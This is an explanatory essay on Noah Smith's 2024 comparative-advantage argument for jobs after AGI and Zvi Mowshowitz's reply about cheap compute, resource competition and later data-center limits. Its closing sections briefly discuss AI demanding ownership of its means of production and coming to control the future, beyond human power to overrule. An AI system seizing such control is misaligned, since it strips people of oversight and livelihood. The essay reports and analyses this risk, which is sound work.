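# Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Noah Smith on comparative advantage and jobs after AGI

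## What did Noah Smith argue?

In March 2024 the economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that most people might still have good jobs at good pay even if AI became better than people at every job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes mainly about AI, replied within days in his newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase* that this was possible in theory but very unlikely in practice. Both were discussing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do every task at least as well as a person can.

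Mowshowitz accepted comparative advantage, the textbook economic principle behind Smith's post, but disagreed with him about how scarce the computing power that AI runs on ("compute") would be. Smith's argument requires compute to be scarce enough that its owners can always earn more by using it for something other than replacing a doctor or a bricklayer. Smith thought some scarcity of this kind would always exist. Mowshowitz thought compute would have to become, and stay, enormously more expensive than it was in 2024, and he saw little reason to expect that.

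Smith is an economist by training. He studied for a doctorate at the University of Michigan, taught finance at Stony Brook University and wrote a column for Bloomberg Opinion until late 2021, when he left to write his newsletter, *Noahpinion*, full time. In *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?* he calls it a techno-optimist blog, meaning that he thinks new technology will matter more than most people realize and will usually do more good than harm. Mowshowitz is a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering who also worked at the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

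The free preview of Smith's post, *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, ends just after its best-known example, before he discusses compute or any of the conditions on his argument. The full text is in the 2026 repost, which has a new introduction.

### The fear he was answering

Smith wrote the post for the engineers, founders and investors he knows in the AI business, nearly all of whom expect their work to put a lot of people out of a job. As he reconstructs their reasoning, AI companies keep automating more of the tasks that people get paid to do. Workers crowd into the remaining tasks, which drives down their pay. Once AI can do everything, wages fall below what a person needs to live on, and most people survive on welfare paid for by the owners of the AI.

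Smith first responds with historical evidence that wages rose even as machines took over most farm work and then much factory work. The median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. People kept finding new kinds of paid work, such as "digital media marketing", which nobody did in 1950.

Smith knows the objection that earlier machines could do only some things and AGI could do them all, so he does not rest his case on history. He accepts that AI may someday beat people at every conceivable task, and he does not rely on some special human skill surviving. The rest of his post is about a world where AI is better than people at everything.

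### Comparative advantage

A producer has an *absolute advantage* at a task if it does the task better than someone else. (Smith also calls this "competitive advantage".) It has a *comparative advantage* if it can do the task at a lower *opportunity cost* than someone else, where opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. A person can be worse than everybody at everything and still have a comparative advantage at something. Smith imagines himself as such a person, whose comparative advantage is drawing portraits because he is slightly less bad at that than at anything else.

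Smith's main example is a venture capitalist named Marc who types faster and is better at making deals than anyone he could hire. Marc still hires a secretary because typing would take time away from making deals.

Smith gives no figures for Marc, but invented ones make the mechanism easier to see. Suppose an hour of Marc's time is worth $1,000 in deals and he can type a letter in fifteen minutes. The secretary needs an hour and could earn $30 elsewhere in that time. Typing the letter would cost Marc $250 in lost deals but cost the secretary only $30 in lost earnings. Any fee between $30 and $250 therefore leaves both better off, even though Marc types four times as fast.

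The upper end of that range depends on what Marc's time is worth. If his deals brought in only $100 an hour, typing the letter himself would cost him $25, so he would have no reason to pay a secretary the $30 it takes to hire one. The secretary's job therefore depends on Marc having something much more valuable to do and not having time for both. Smith calls this second condition a *producer-specific constraint*, a limit that binds one kind of producer and not the other. There is only one Marc, and his hours are limited. If he could copy himself for free, one copy would make deals while another typed, and he wouldn't need the secretary.

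Smith had already used the example in *Generative AI*, a late-2022 post he wrote with roon, a pseudonymous engineer at OpenAI. They took it from a textbook by the economist Greg Mankiw, who got it from Paul Samuelson. Econlib's *Comparative Advantage*, a teaching page, uses the basketball player Michael Jordan in Marc's place and traces the idea to David Ricardo in the early 1800s. Ricardo wanted to explain why a country would import goods that it could make with less labor than the country selling them.

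Comparative advantage requires one producer's lead over another to be larger in some goods than in others, as James Mill's 1821 restatement of the principle, reprinted by Econlib, shows. In his example, a quantity of cloth takes 100 days of labor in Poland and 150 in England, while a quantity of corn takes 100 days in Poland and 200 in England. Poland is better at both, but England takes 1.5 times as long to produce cloth and twice as long to produce corn, so both countries gain if England makes cloth and trades it for Polish corn. If corn also took 150 days in England, England's disadvantage would be the same in both goods, and Mill concludes that no trade would take place. Smith leaves out this case when he writes that every person and every AI always has a comparative advantage at something.

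Smith thinks the typist's situation is common. He writes that somewhere in the developed world there is probably a worker who is worse than you at every job skill. That worker still has a job, and more than likely a decent living, because you are only one person and your time is limited.

### From the typist to the data center

Smith argues that compute limits AI in the same way that limited hours limit Marc. An AI system uses compute every time it runs, while human brains and muscles use none. Energy would not work as the limit, because people need it too. However fast companies build more compute, the total will still be finite at any moment, and so will the amount of AI that can run on it.

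This part of the argument also goes back to the joint 2022 post, where Smith and roon compared Marc's day with the limited resources available for AI. They quoted roon's line that using the most advanced applications means "lighting a pile of GPUs on fire" (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing). However, they expected AI to work quite differently from people, so they thought it would mostly make human workers more productive. They said they could not rule out AI that outperforms people at everything, which is the premise of the 2024 post.

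Smith argues that if compute is finite and AI can do any job, someone has to decide which jobs it does. Using AI for one task means giving up what it could have produced elsewhere. He illustrates this with what he calls a toy example, in which the unit is one gigaflop of compute. Strictly speaking, a gigaflop measures speed (a billion calculations per second), but here it means one unit of AI.

The gigaflop produces $1,000 of value when an AI uses it for a one-hour doctor's appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment is a net loss of $1,000. The human doctor gives up much less by seeing the patient, because nothing else she could do with the hour is worth close to $2,000.

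Smith does not say what her other work is worth. If it is worth $50, the total is $1,050 when the AI sees the patient and she does that other work, and $2,200 when she sees the patient and the AI does the engineering. Although the AI is five times better at medicine, she has the comparative advantage in it because her opportunity cost is lower. Each dollar's worth of medicine costs 25 cents of other work if she provides it and two dollars of engineering if the AI does.

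A market leads to the same result. An AI appointment is worth only $1,000 to the clinic, while an engineering firm can pay up to $2,000 for the same gigaflop. So the clinic hires the human doctor and pays her up to $200 an hour, the value of what she produces in that time.

That would preserve her job but not make it well paid. Smith expects the high pay to come from the wealth that AI would create. He writes that if AI makes the economy grow by 10% or 20% a year, society will quickly become fabulously rich, and he imagines real output of $10 million per person. (Starting from $85,000, roughly the American figure in 2024, reaching that level would take about 26 years at 20% and about 50 years at 10%.) He argues that people that rich would not hesitate to spend $300 on a haircut or $2,000 on a doctor's appointment. The $200 in the toy example is then presumably the value of an hour with a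 human doctor at one level of wealth, and it rises as her patients get richer. The work left to people might instead be hairdressing or bricklaying, and Smith expects many of the jobs to look much like those of 2024.

Within a week of publishing, Smith restated the condition in emails that the blogger Steve Newman later posted as *Conversation with Noah Smith*. Newman asked why an owner interested only in material wealth would support human workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. Smith answered that for comparative advantage to work, "you need some sort of producer-specific constraint", which in this case means a limit on how much compute anyone can build. He agreed with Newman's summary that if such a natural constraint exists, there should be plenty of work for people. He also pointed out that this matters only if AI replaces all human skills, because if there are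 still things only people can do, people stay valuable even without a limit on compute.

### "You just don't understand how cheap compute will get"

Smith says he kept hearing roughly this objection from technologists, and he added an update to the post to answer it. One commenter had asked whether AI would become exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels had, and what would remain of the argument if AI were abundant.

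Smith's answer depends on the difference between what a unit of AI costs to make and what it costs to use. The cost of making it, in chips and electricity, can fall arbitrarily low. The cost of using it is an opportunity cost, the value of its best other use, and Smith argues that abundance raises this cost. More AI means that society produces more and so has more to spend. Part of that spending goes to the things AI does best, which raises the price AI can command there. At the higher price, it makes no sense to use AI for its least valuable tasks, even those it does far better than a person.

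In the toy example, even if a gigaflop cost only a cent to produce, the clinic would have to pay more than $2,000 for it as long as someone else would pay $2,000 to use it for engineering. Smith claims that growing demand will keep creating such uses, however many gigaflops there are. He concludes that "there is no amount of physical abundance that will make comparative advantage irrelevant here", and that AI's opportunity cost will keep rising without limit as AI produces more value.

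### How sure he was, and what still worried him

Smith's text is more cautious than his title, which reads like a forecast. His central claim is that, in a world where AI is better at everything, well-paid work for nearly everyone is "possible — perhaps even likely". He also says it is possible that people will keep doing many jobs indefinitely, and possible that the pay will be good. He titles one section "'Possible' doesn't mean 'guaranteed'", and in the 2026 introduction he complains that most readers thought he was promising this outcome. But in his update on abundance, he says without hedging that enough compute could not make comparative advantage irrelevant.

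Smith holds back mainly because comparative advantage is only one force in an economy. Economists devised the concept to explain international trade, and trade theorists have since found many other factors. Smith mentions Paul Krugman's Nobel-winning New Trade Theory. The limitation that scares him most is competition for a shared resource, as illustrated by the fate of horses after the motor vehicle. He fears that people and AI might compete for energy. In a second update, he qualifies his argument again by citing a formal model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages drop suddenly once machines can do every task.

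Smith lists three things to worry about even if the jobs survive, one of which is inequality. Most people might keep their jobs and get a small raise while the few who own the AI infrastructure become richer than anyone has ever been. He doubts that doctors and hairdressers would be content with 10% more if Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, became quadrillionaires.

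Smith also raises the problem of adjustment. Comparative advantage can shift quickly as AI improves, but people retrain slowly, as they did when America's industrial Rust Belt declined and when Chinese imports surged. He imagines AI taking over medicine and people being needed again ten years later, when compute has more valuable uses but the medical schools have withered.

The last is that AI "will successfully demand ownership of its own means of production". The rest of the post assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits. Smith says this might stop being true, and he offers no remedy.

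## Why does Mowshowitz think compute will be too cheap to protect jobs?

Mowshowitz begins by agreeing with Smith. He calls comparative advantage standard economics and says it is worth learning for readers who don't know it. In his version of Marc and the typist, Alice is better than Carol at every job, but Carol still finds work.

Carol has a job because Alice runs out of hours before she runs out of work worth paying someone to do. Mowshowitz objects that people can copy AI, so only the compute for running the copies can run out, and companies can build more of that. Unlike Alice's hours, the supply of AI may therefore be *elastic*, meaning that it grows readily when the price rises above the cost of producing more.

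Mowshowitz agrees that a tight enough limit on compute would save jobs, whether it came from a chip shortage, an energy shortage or a government. Given such a limit, he also accepts Smith's example, in which engineering firms bid the price of a gigaflop up to nearly $2,000 and the human doctor keeps her job.

Mowshowitz calls the prospect of lasting compute scarcity "quite the dim hope". He thinks compute would stay expensive only if the world hit a hard limit, such as running out of a vital element (he suggests rare earths or neon) with no way to get by on less of it. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms become more efficient every year. In Smith's scenario, AI is better than people at everything, including designing chips and algorithms, and its owners would profit enormously from using it to improve them.

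### What an hour of AI costs

Mowshowitz listed prices from March 2024 to show how far below $2,000 compute was. A gigaflop cost about $0.03. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Nvidia claimed that its new Blackwell chips would be 25 times as power-efficient as earlier ones when grouped together, so he thought it unwise to count on electricity costs to keep compute scarce.

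The $0.03 is not comparable with Smith's $2,000. It is the purchase price of a gigaflop in the strict sense of chip speed, not of Smith's unit of AI, and the hardware runs for years. One gigaflop would not run an AI doctor. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip at the time, delivers roughly a million gigaflops. At $0.03 each, those would cost about $30,000, close to the chip's actual price.

Token prices allow a fairer comparison. Suppose the AI and the patient speak 9,000 words in an hour, or about 12,000 tokens, and the AI does half the talking. At GPT-4's prices, its 6,000 tokens of output would cost $0.36. The input would cost more, because the model processes the whole conversation again each time it replies. If it replies 60 times and processes an average of 6,000 tokens each time, the input would total 360,000 tokens and cost $10.80, bringing the price of the appointment to about $11.

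This is only a rough guide, because GPT-4 was not five times better than a doctor, and an AI that good might use far more compute. If it used a hundred times as much, the appointment would cost $1,100, enough to protect the human doctor's job in Smith's example. Mowshowitz's figure of $0.03 therefore makes the gap look much bigger than it was.

His Blackwell figure is also weaker than it looks, because it covers only the electricity part of the cost. Analysts at the bank UBS thought the new chip might sell for as much as $50,000, about double its predecessor's price, and Nvidia said it trained AI 2.5 times as fast. At that price, a dollar spent on chips would buy only about a quarter more computing.

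### How low the wage could go

In Smith's example, an appointment with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and one with a human doctor is worth $200. Let *p* be the price of the compute for one AI appointment. The most a clinic would pay the human doctor depends on whether several of her appointments can replace one AI appointment.

Suppose the clinic can get $1,000 worth of medicine either from five of the doctor's appointments or from compute that costs *p*. It will hire her only if five appointments cost no more than *p*, so her wage per appointment can't exceed *p*/5. It also can't exceed $200, the value of what she produces. If *p* is Mowshowitz's $0.03, the most she can earn per appointment is $0.006, a little over half a cent.

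Often, though, five mediocre appointments aren't worth as much as one excellent one. If the patient needs just one, choosing the AI yields a net gain of $1,000 − *p*, and choosing the doctor yields $200 − *w*, where *w* is her wage. She is the better choice only if *w* is no more than *p* − $800, so her wage ceiling is now the smaller of that amount and $200. If compute costs less than $800, she can't get the job at any positive wage.

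| Price of compute for one appointment | Highest wage if five human appointments replace one by AI | Highest wage if the patient needs only one appointment |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $900 | $180 | $100 |
| $500 | $100 | none |
| $110 | $22 | none |
| $11 | $2.20 | none |
| $0.03 | $0.006 | none |

The doctor has the same comparative advantage in every row. Her advantage depends on how much engineering she and the AI would each give up to see a patient, and cheaper compute doesn't change those amounts. At $0.03 she still has the advantage, but it is worth less than a cent. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the general point that comparative advantage means some human labor will keep some value, but that we can't infer anything from it about wages or the number of jobs.

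Smith expected a much richer society to pay doctors much more. But if patients care only about the quality of the medicine, growth will raise a doctor's pay only if it also raises the price of compute. Suppose growth made every appointment ten times as valuable, so that the AI's was worth $10,000 and the doctor's $2,000. It would still take five of her appointments to replace one of the AI's, so *p*/5 would still cap her wage. For a patient who needs only one appointment, the cap would drop to *p* − $8,000.

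### Does abundance make compute more expensive?

Smith says in his update that growth will do this, because a richer society spends more on AI's best uses. He went further in the comments under his post, writing that AI could become more abundant "by a thousand trillion trillion quadrillion orders of magnitude" and comparative advantage would still not disappear. Mowshowitz cited this comment as evidence that he wasn't attacking a straw man. Smith is right that comparative advantage would survive, but the doctor's wage depends on the price of compute.

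One reader defended Smith by imagining an AI that could earn $1,000 an hour trading stocks or $100 an hour seeing patients. Using it for medicine would cost its owner $900 an hour in lost profit. Another reader answered that only a limited number of AIs could earn $1,000 an hour from stocks. If an AI costs one cent an hour to run, people will keep starting more AI traders, but a billion of them couldn't each earn $1,000 an hour, because that would take a trillion dollars an hour in trading profits. Once an extra trader would earn less than $100 an hour, people will start AI doctors instead. They will stop only when another AI doctor would earn less than a cent an hour, and by then a human doctor would have to work for less than a cent an hour too.

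I think the second reader is right, provided that people can keep adding compute.

 

AI's opportunity cost is set by the best use that still lacks compute, which may be worth far less than the best use overall. Imagine a town with 1,000 hours of engineering work worth $2,000 each and 1,000 patients whose treatment is worth $1,000 each, where one gigaflop can do an hour of engineering or treat one patient. If the town has 900 gigaflops, engineering firms bid the price up to nearly $2,000. If it has 1,500, all the engineering gets done and 500 gigaflops are left for medicine, so the price is at most $1,000. If it has 2,500, some sit idle and the price falls to the cost of running them. Compute is finite in all three cases, but it is scarce enough to protect a doctor's full wage only in the first two.

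Smith would reply that the town's demand will grow as it gets richer. That would push the price back up if the supply of gigaflops were fixed. But if a gigaflop costs $1 to produce and sells for $2,000, companies will build more until the price falls close to $1. Extra demand then leads to more compute at about the same price, so it protects wages only while it grows faster than companies can add supply.

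Smith gave a reason to think that builders can't keep up. Under Rock's Law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices haven't risen that fast, so he inferred that bottlenecks specific to compute were responsible. But a more expensive factory can still make computing cheaper if it produces enough of it. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006.

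In their emails, Newman pointed out that companies could keep building factories, or fall back on the previous generation if the newest became too expensive, and Smith agreed. Newman also asked whether the overriding long-run aim wouldn't be to get better at turning energy into compute. Smith answered, "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations," which is much less confident than his claim that no amount of abundance could matter.

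### "Corner case" or baseline?

Mowshowitz grants that Smith's outcome is possible in "some corner worlds" where AI is very capable and compute is severely limited. But he calls it absurd as a baseline expectation, and he objects to Smith treating it as a reason not to worry about jobs. This criticism applies fairly to Smith's description of the outcome as "perhaps even likely" and to his update on abundance, but less so to the section where he explains why the outcome isn't guaranteed.

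Mowshowitz thinks Smith's post is typical of how even very good economists approach AI. They have often heard that this time is different, only to see the usual patterns hold, so they expect the same again. He believes they are essentially right about the short term, but he objects that Smith writes down numbers like $2,000 for a gigaflop without asking what sort of world would produce them.

Mowshowitz was also unimpressed by two of the three worries Smith offered instead. He saw no explanation of why it would be bad for some people to become very rich, and he thought a society with that much wealth could easily afford the costs of adjustment. He did share the worry about AI demanding ownership of the means of production, which he read as an economist's way of saying AI would soon control everything.

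Smith responded in a Twitter thread. In his next weekly post, *AI #57*, Mowshowitz describes the thread as a complaint that his tone was too aggressive. Smith had also told a New York Times writer that a single regulation, limiting the share of energy that can go to data centers, would protect human jobs. Mowshowitz replied that in that case they agreed in principle, since a government could create the scarcity that markets would not. But he said the government would have to raise the price of compute by orders of magnitude and keep it there worldwide, which would make many useful things far more expensive. He thought it would be easier and better to stop anyone from training an AGI.

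### What has happened to compute since 2024

The cost of AI of any given quality has fallen about tenfold a year, according to Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The world's supply of AI compute has also grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022, according to Newman, and was doubling every seven months in 2026.

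Yet demand has grown even faster, largely because of AI agents that work for minutes or hours on a single request. Newman reports that rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, have begun to rise sharply. Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in March 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier because better models produce more valuable output on it. This is the effect Smith described, in which the same chip becomes worth more because its alternative uses have become more valuable.

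The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year, while the compute available to AI labs has been tripling. If both trends held, a lab would have to earn over three times as much from each unit of compute as it did the year before. He adds that there is no deep reason why the revenue trend should continue.

Even if compute cost ten times as much, it would not help Smith's doctor much. The GPT-4 appointment would cost $110 instead of $11. If five of her appointments could replace one by the AI, she could earn at most $22 for each. If the patient needed only one appointment, she would get no work. The tenfold increase would also offset only about one year's decline in the cost of a given capability.

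The newest models, however, have become more expensive. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that a shortage will raise the price of the most advanced AI, while everyday users move to smaller, cheaper models that soon match what today's best can do. But a clinic only needs an AI that is good enough at medicine, and once one exists, later models will probably do the same work for less money.

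### Phones and the memory shortage

Mowshowitz wrote that if compute were expensive enough to save people's jobs, most people could not afford a phone or a computer. Something faintly like this has started to happen. *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More as AI's Memory Hunger Squeezes* (Faisal, 2026) cites the market research firm IDC, according to which AI orders and long-term supply agreements now absorb about half of the world's memory-chip capacity. IDC expects PC shipments to fall 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to their lowest level since 2005.

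The same is happening to phones. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that IDC expects shipments to fall 14% in 2026 and 12.6% in 2027, and the average price to rise 16.5% to $682 in 2027. The drop is steepest for cheap phones. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) gives a forecast of 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025.

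Still, manufacturers would ship 953 million phones in 2027, which is far from the world Mowshowitz described. Compute has become scarce enough to make phones noticeably more expensive, but its price is still far below those in Smith's example.

The shortage may not last, either. IDC expects no relief until late 2028, but another research firm, Counterpoint, expects phone shipments to grow about 6% that year, which would bring them to 86% of their 2025 level, according to GeekRadar's *Why a 6% smartphone rebound would still leave shipments below 2025* (2026). Companies are building new chip factories. Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis forecast that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft would spend a combined $600 billion that year, a figure discussed on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Much of that money pays for compute that will arrive only in later years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due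 to increasing lead times* finds that these delays get longer as projects get bigger, so high prices can persist before supply catches up.

Dylan Patel expects that by 2030 the tightest limit on how fast compute can grow will be the supply of machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML makes about 70 of these machines a year and should reach about 100 a year by then. The total amount of compute would still increase every year.

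Smith's argument depends on a shortage of compute that lasts as long as people need jobs and keeps getting worse. If AI needs less compute each year to do a doctor's work, the price of compute has to rise just as fast to keep the ceiling on her wage from falling. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the price has to rise sixfold a year.

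## Would people and AI compete for the same resources?

A doctor whose pay had fallen to $22 an appointment could still live comfortably if food, housing and electricity were cheap enough. Smith was most afraid that AI could make them expensive. He gave the example of horses, which had a comparative advantage in pulling things but mostly disappeared once motor vehicles arrived.

According to Smith, the scarce resources were urban land for stables and the human time and effort needed to raise horses. Motor vehicles gave people more profitable uses for both, so they "sent their horses to the glue factory". Feed was not the problem, since calories became cheaper over time.

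Smith thought that if people and AI competed for a resource, it would be energy, because both need it, while a shortage of compute holds back only AI. AI might become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until most people couldn't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food. If producing more compute took only more energy, he wrote, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings" to get more AI.

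Competition for land and energy would undo Smith's example of the human doctor. She keeps her job because nothing else she could do with her time is worth much, but the example leaves out the land and energy needed to support her. Suppose the amount that supports her for a day could instead run AI that does $3,000 worth of engineering. If she sees eight patients at $200 each, she earns $1,600, so a data center could outbid her for everything she needs to live, even though she still has a comparative advantage in medicine. Ricardo's theory explains what two countries should trade, but it assumes that both will continue to exist.

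Smith had two reasons to think people could avoid the horses' fate. He expected most governments to limit the resources AI could use, or tax its owners, if human lives were at stake. He also doubted that energy was the only bottleneck. If chip factories can't keep up, data centers have little use for extra electricity, and people can still afford it.

His evidence for the second reason was Rock's Law, the observation that a chip factory's cost doubles every four years. He thought nobody could reallocate the bottlenecks behind that rise between making chips and feeding people. But after twenty years a factory would cost 32 times as much, and building it would use 32 times the value of engineers' time, machinery, construction and power. Some of that is highly specialized, such as the machines that print chips, but much of the rest could have been used to build houses. So Rock's Law is at least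 as good a reason to expect competition for resources as to rule it out.

Mowshowitz applied the horse story directly to people, who also take "quite a lot of time, space, money, calories, effort" to raise and maintain. He expected building and running more compute to compete with people for those resources unless compute hit a hard limit, which he thought very unlikely.

His point about elastic supply also works in people's favor, though. If AI can design better chips, it can presumably design better solar panels and farms, so energy and food might become cheaper even while data centers use more power and land. The supply of land is harder to increase, and the cost of land did more than the cost of feed to price out horses.

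### Are people different from horses?

Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argued that they are. He had claimed in an earlier essay that AGI would not make human labor worthless, and many readers had responded by asking about horses.

Tabarrok begins his reply with the idea of a *perfect substitute*, an input that can replace another in every use at a fixed rate of exchange. He thinks engines came close to being one for horses because they were about 100 times better at everything horses did. AI is likely to be more uneven. It might do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists, so an extra human economist would free up AI for programming. He notes that even workers with and without college degrees are not perfect substitutes.

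Unlike horses, people can also use new technology. Food prices have plummeted, yet farmers still earn a good living because tractors let each of them produce far more. Finally, people own the machines. When engines made farming and transport cheaper, consumers spent most of the savings on things horses couldn't provide, but the owners of AI can spend their gains on things other people make.

Tabarrok admits that this is not a mathematical deduction. It could fail if robots of roughly human intelligence became affordable while AI stopped getting smarter, because the robots would replace many workers without making society much richer. It could also fail if people came to live mostly in virtual worlds and spent their incomes on status goods that only AI could produce.

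Some readers rejected his account of the horses. One thought it obviously false that engines were equally superior at every task. Another pointed out that horses reproduce, find their own food, heal themselves and learn new skills, and that none of this saved most of them. Manufacturers could make engines faster and more cheaply than breeders could raise horses, so an engine only had to be slightly better at a job to replace a horse. The first reader estimated that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes to start.

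This is the strongest reply to Tabarrok, because imperfect substitution doesn't guarantee that people can earn a living. He grants that more AI could let people produce more while the price of what they produce falls even faster. A person's work has to pay for food and shelter, just as a horse's work had to pay for its stable. According to Tabarrok himself, Mowshowitz accepts that labor would keep some value but thinks it might be worth less than subsistence. The tractor example doesn't settle this either, since under Smith's premise AI would be the better driver.

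Ownership is a more convincing difference. Someone who owns farmland gets richer when a data center bids for it, while a renter who owns nothing only faces a higher rent. Another critic of Tabarrok's argued that AI companies would eventually want people's land and not their labor, and compared this to the enclosures in England, when landowners fenced off common land that villagers had used to support themselves.

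### What Smith and Newman agreed

Newman raised the same problem in his emails with Smith from March 21 to 28, 2024. He asked why an owner who cared only about material wealth wouldn't put everything into chip factories, which he expected to pay for themselves fairly soon. A farm robot could clear land for a factory, farmland could hold solar panels, and the materials used to maintain houses could build more robots.

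Smith compared this to a classic classroom example in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. Economists would call even that outcome efficient in one technical sense, since nobody can help the starving without taking something from the owner. Smith didn't dispute that the owner in Newman's question might choose the factories if technology made it easy enough to turn energy into compute.

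He then proposed his limit on the energy that goes to data centers, which would work either way. He also liked the idea of nationalizing natural resources and paying the proceeds to ordinary people, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does with some of the state's oil money. He thought this would be easier than collectivizing AI and would have the same result in the long run.

Newman summed up their agreement in four points:

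1. If some natural constraint stops people from efficiently turning resources into ever more AI, comparative advantage applies and there should be plenty of work.
2. An artificial constraint, such as a limit on energy for data centers, would have the same result.
3. Governments could instead distribute wealth, for example by nationalizing natural resources. People might not find conventional jobs, but they wouldn't need them.
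4. If none of this happens, a potentially large part of the population would fall into poverty, but this should be quite avoidable.

Smith replied that this sounded right, but added that the fourth point applies only if AI replaces human skills across the board. Newman responded that he didn't expect any serious natural constraint. On that view, which Mowshowitz shares, people's livelihoods would depend on the second and third points, which are both government policies.

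An energy limit would also do less than the second point suggests. It could keep electricity affordable at home, but the amount of AI that a given amount of power can run keeps growing. Suppose a government froze the energy used by data centers. If the computing needed for a given task fell sixfold a year, as recent estimates of algorithmic progress suggest, the same power would do nearly 8,000 times as much AI work after five years. Unless demand grew that fast too, the price of an AI appointment would fall, and the human doctor's pay would fall with it. The government would have to keep tightening the limit to protect her wage. A fixed limit could still protect her access to food and power, but she would need an income to buy them.

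### Smith's restatements in 2026

Smith reposted his essay on March 28, 2026, according to Personal Learnings' *Noahpinion*, an online index of his posts. In the new introduction, he stressed that his claim had been conditional. He had said that people *might* always have good jobs, and that one reason they might was a limit on AI that doesn't apply to people.

He now gave two examples of such a limit: a shortage of compute, and a restriction on the energy, land and other resources that data centers can use. He said both came down to "some sort of restriction on data centers". He now said the economic danger was less that AI would take all the jobs than that it would "gobble up all the land and energy". He therefore favored laws to prevent this, though perhaps not the "hard cap" that he attributed to Senator Bernie Sanders. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced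 the AI Data Center Moratorium Act that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *War on data centers a front in vital fight for AI*.

By the summer, New York had approved a one-year pause on permits for large new data centers, and Virginia had introduced a tax on the electricity they use (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Stop banning data centers while binging Netflix and using ChatGPT*). On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas halted approvals until the state had audited every data center waiting to connect to its power grid (Cobler and Martinez, 2026, *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed*). He worried that surging demand would make the electricity supply less reliable (KSL, *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit*). In September, he extended the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval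 for data centers*).

Smith responded to the first Texas order later in August with *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. He still thought limiting the physical resources devoted to AI would be good in the long run. But he called data centers the main source of American economic growth and warned that banning them now would put people out of work and damage their retirement savings.

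Mowshowitz rejected the public's objection about water, arguing that data centers use little because they mostly recycle it. He took the concern about energy seriously, since data centers already used more than 7% of American electricity and their share was growing quickly. It was growing even though chips were scarce, so the scarcity had not kept AI from competing with households for power.

Smith considered state bans on data centers harmless while they were confined to places like New York, because companies could build in Texas instead. For the same reason, the limit he proposes for the long run would have to cover nearly everywhere companies could build to protect people from competition with AI. A government may also find it harder to restrain data centers when they use half of the country's electricity if the economy already depends on building them when they use 7%.

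### Did Smith concede the point?

In the August post, Smith quoted his old passage about horses and energy and wrote that "this was the real point of my post". His 2024 post did include both that passage and the condition he restated in August. He wrote then that compute is a constraint specific to AI and that "Energy is not." As far as the argument's logic goes, he can fairly say that he hasn't changed his mind.

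But the emphasis has changed a great deal. In the original post, Smith called good jobs for the vast majority "possible — perhaps even likely". He brought up the horses later, as the most important of several limitations, and called the need for government intervention "an open question" because chip factories might keep compute scarce without it. He ended by saying that "technologists should worry less about human obsolescence". His list of what they should worry about instead didn't include competition for energy.

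In August 2026 Smith wrote that comparative advantage would still mean people are paid to do "something", but he immediately asked how well they would be paid. If the pay didn't cover a decent life, he said, it would be "game over for humanity". That is close to Mowshowitz's objection. Smith has not conceded that compute will become cheap, but he now favors the kind of legal limit that Mowshowitz said Smith's argument would need. His second safeguard is to redistribute AI's income so that people can afford what they need even if their wages don't cover it.

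### Who would enforce the limits?

Both safeguards assume that people still control the government and that the government looks after them. In 2024 Smith could imagine a few AI owners using robot armies to overthrow governments while most people starved, but he thought it unlikely because "societies seem not to allow this".

His own examples are less reassuring. He mentions that agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short of water, and that growing cash crops is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. India was then under British rule, and the people who starved could not vote for the government that might have protected them.

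Competition for resources bears on Mowshowitz's responses to the three worries that Smith did list. Mowshowitz dismissed the worry about inequality, but if land is scarce, the richest bidders help set its price, and they may also have the most influence over any law that would restrain them. His answer to the worry about adjustment is stronger. He argued that if a society couldn't afford to rebuild medical schools that had withered, AI would keep seeing patients for longer.

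Mowshowitz shared the worry that AI would come to own its means of production and so, as he put it, "control the future". He doubted that people could keep owning AI indefinitely. He argued that owning those who produce is inefficient and isn't stable unless the law enforces it. He thought this would be true even if AI were no smarter than people and did what its developers intended.

Mowshowitz accepted that people could do well without jobs if they remained in control and spent some of the new wealth on supporting everyone. If AI owned the data centers, the profits that Smith expects people to spend on haircuts and doctors would go to AI instead, and AI could use them to outbid people for land. A government could then limit the data centers' energy use only if it could still overrule the AI that owned them.

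## What would human work pay if AI could do every job?

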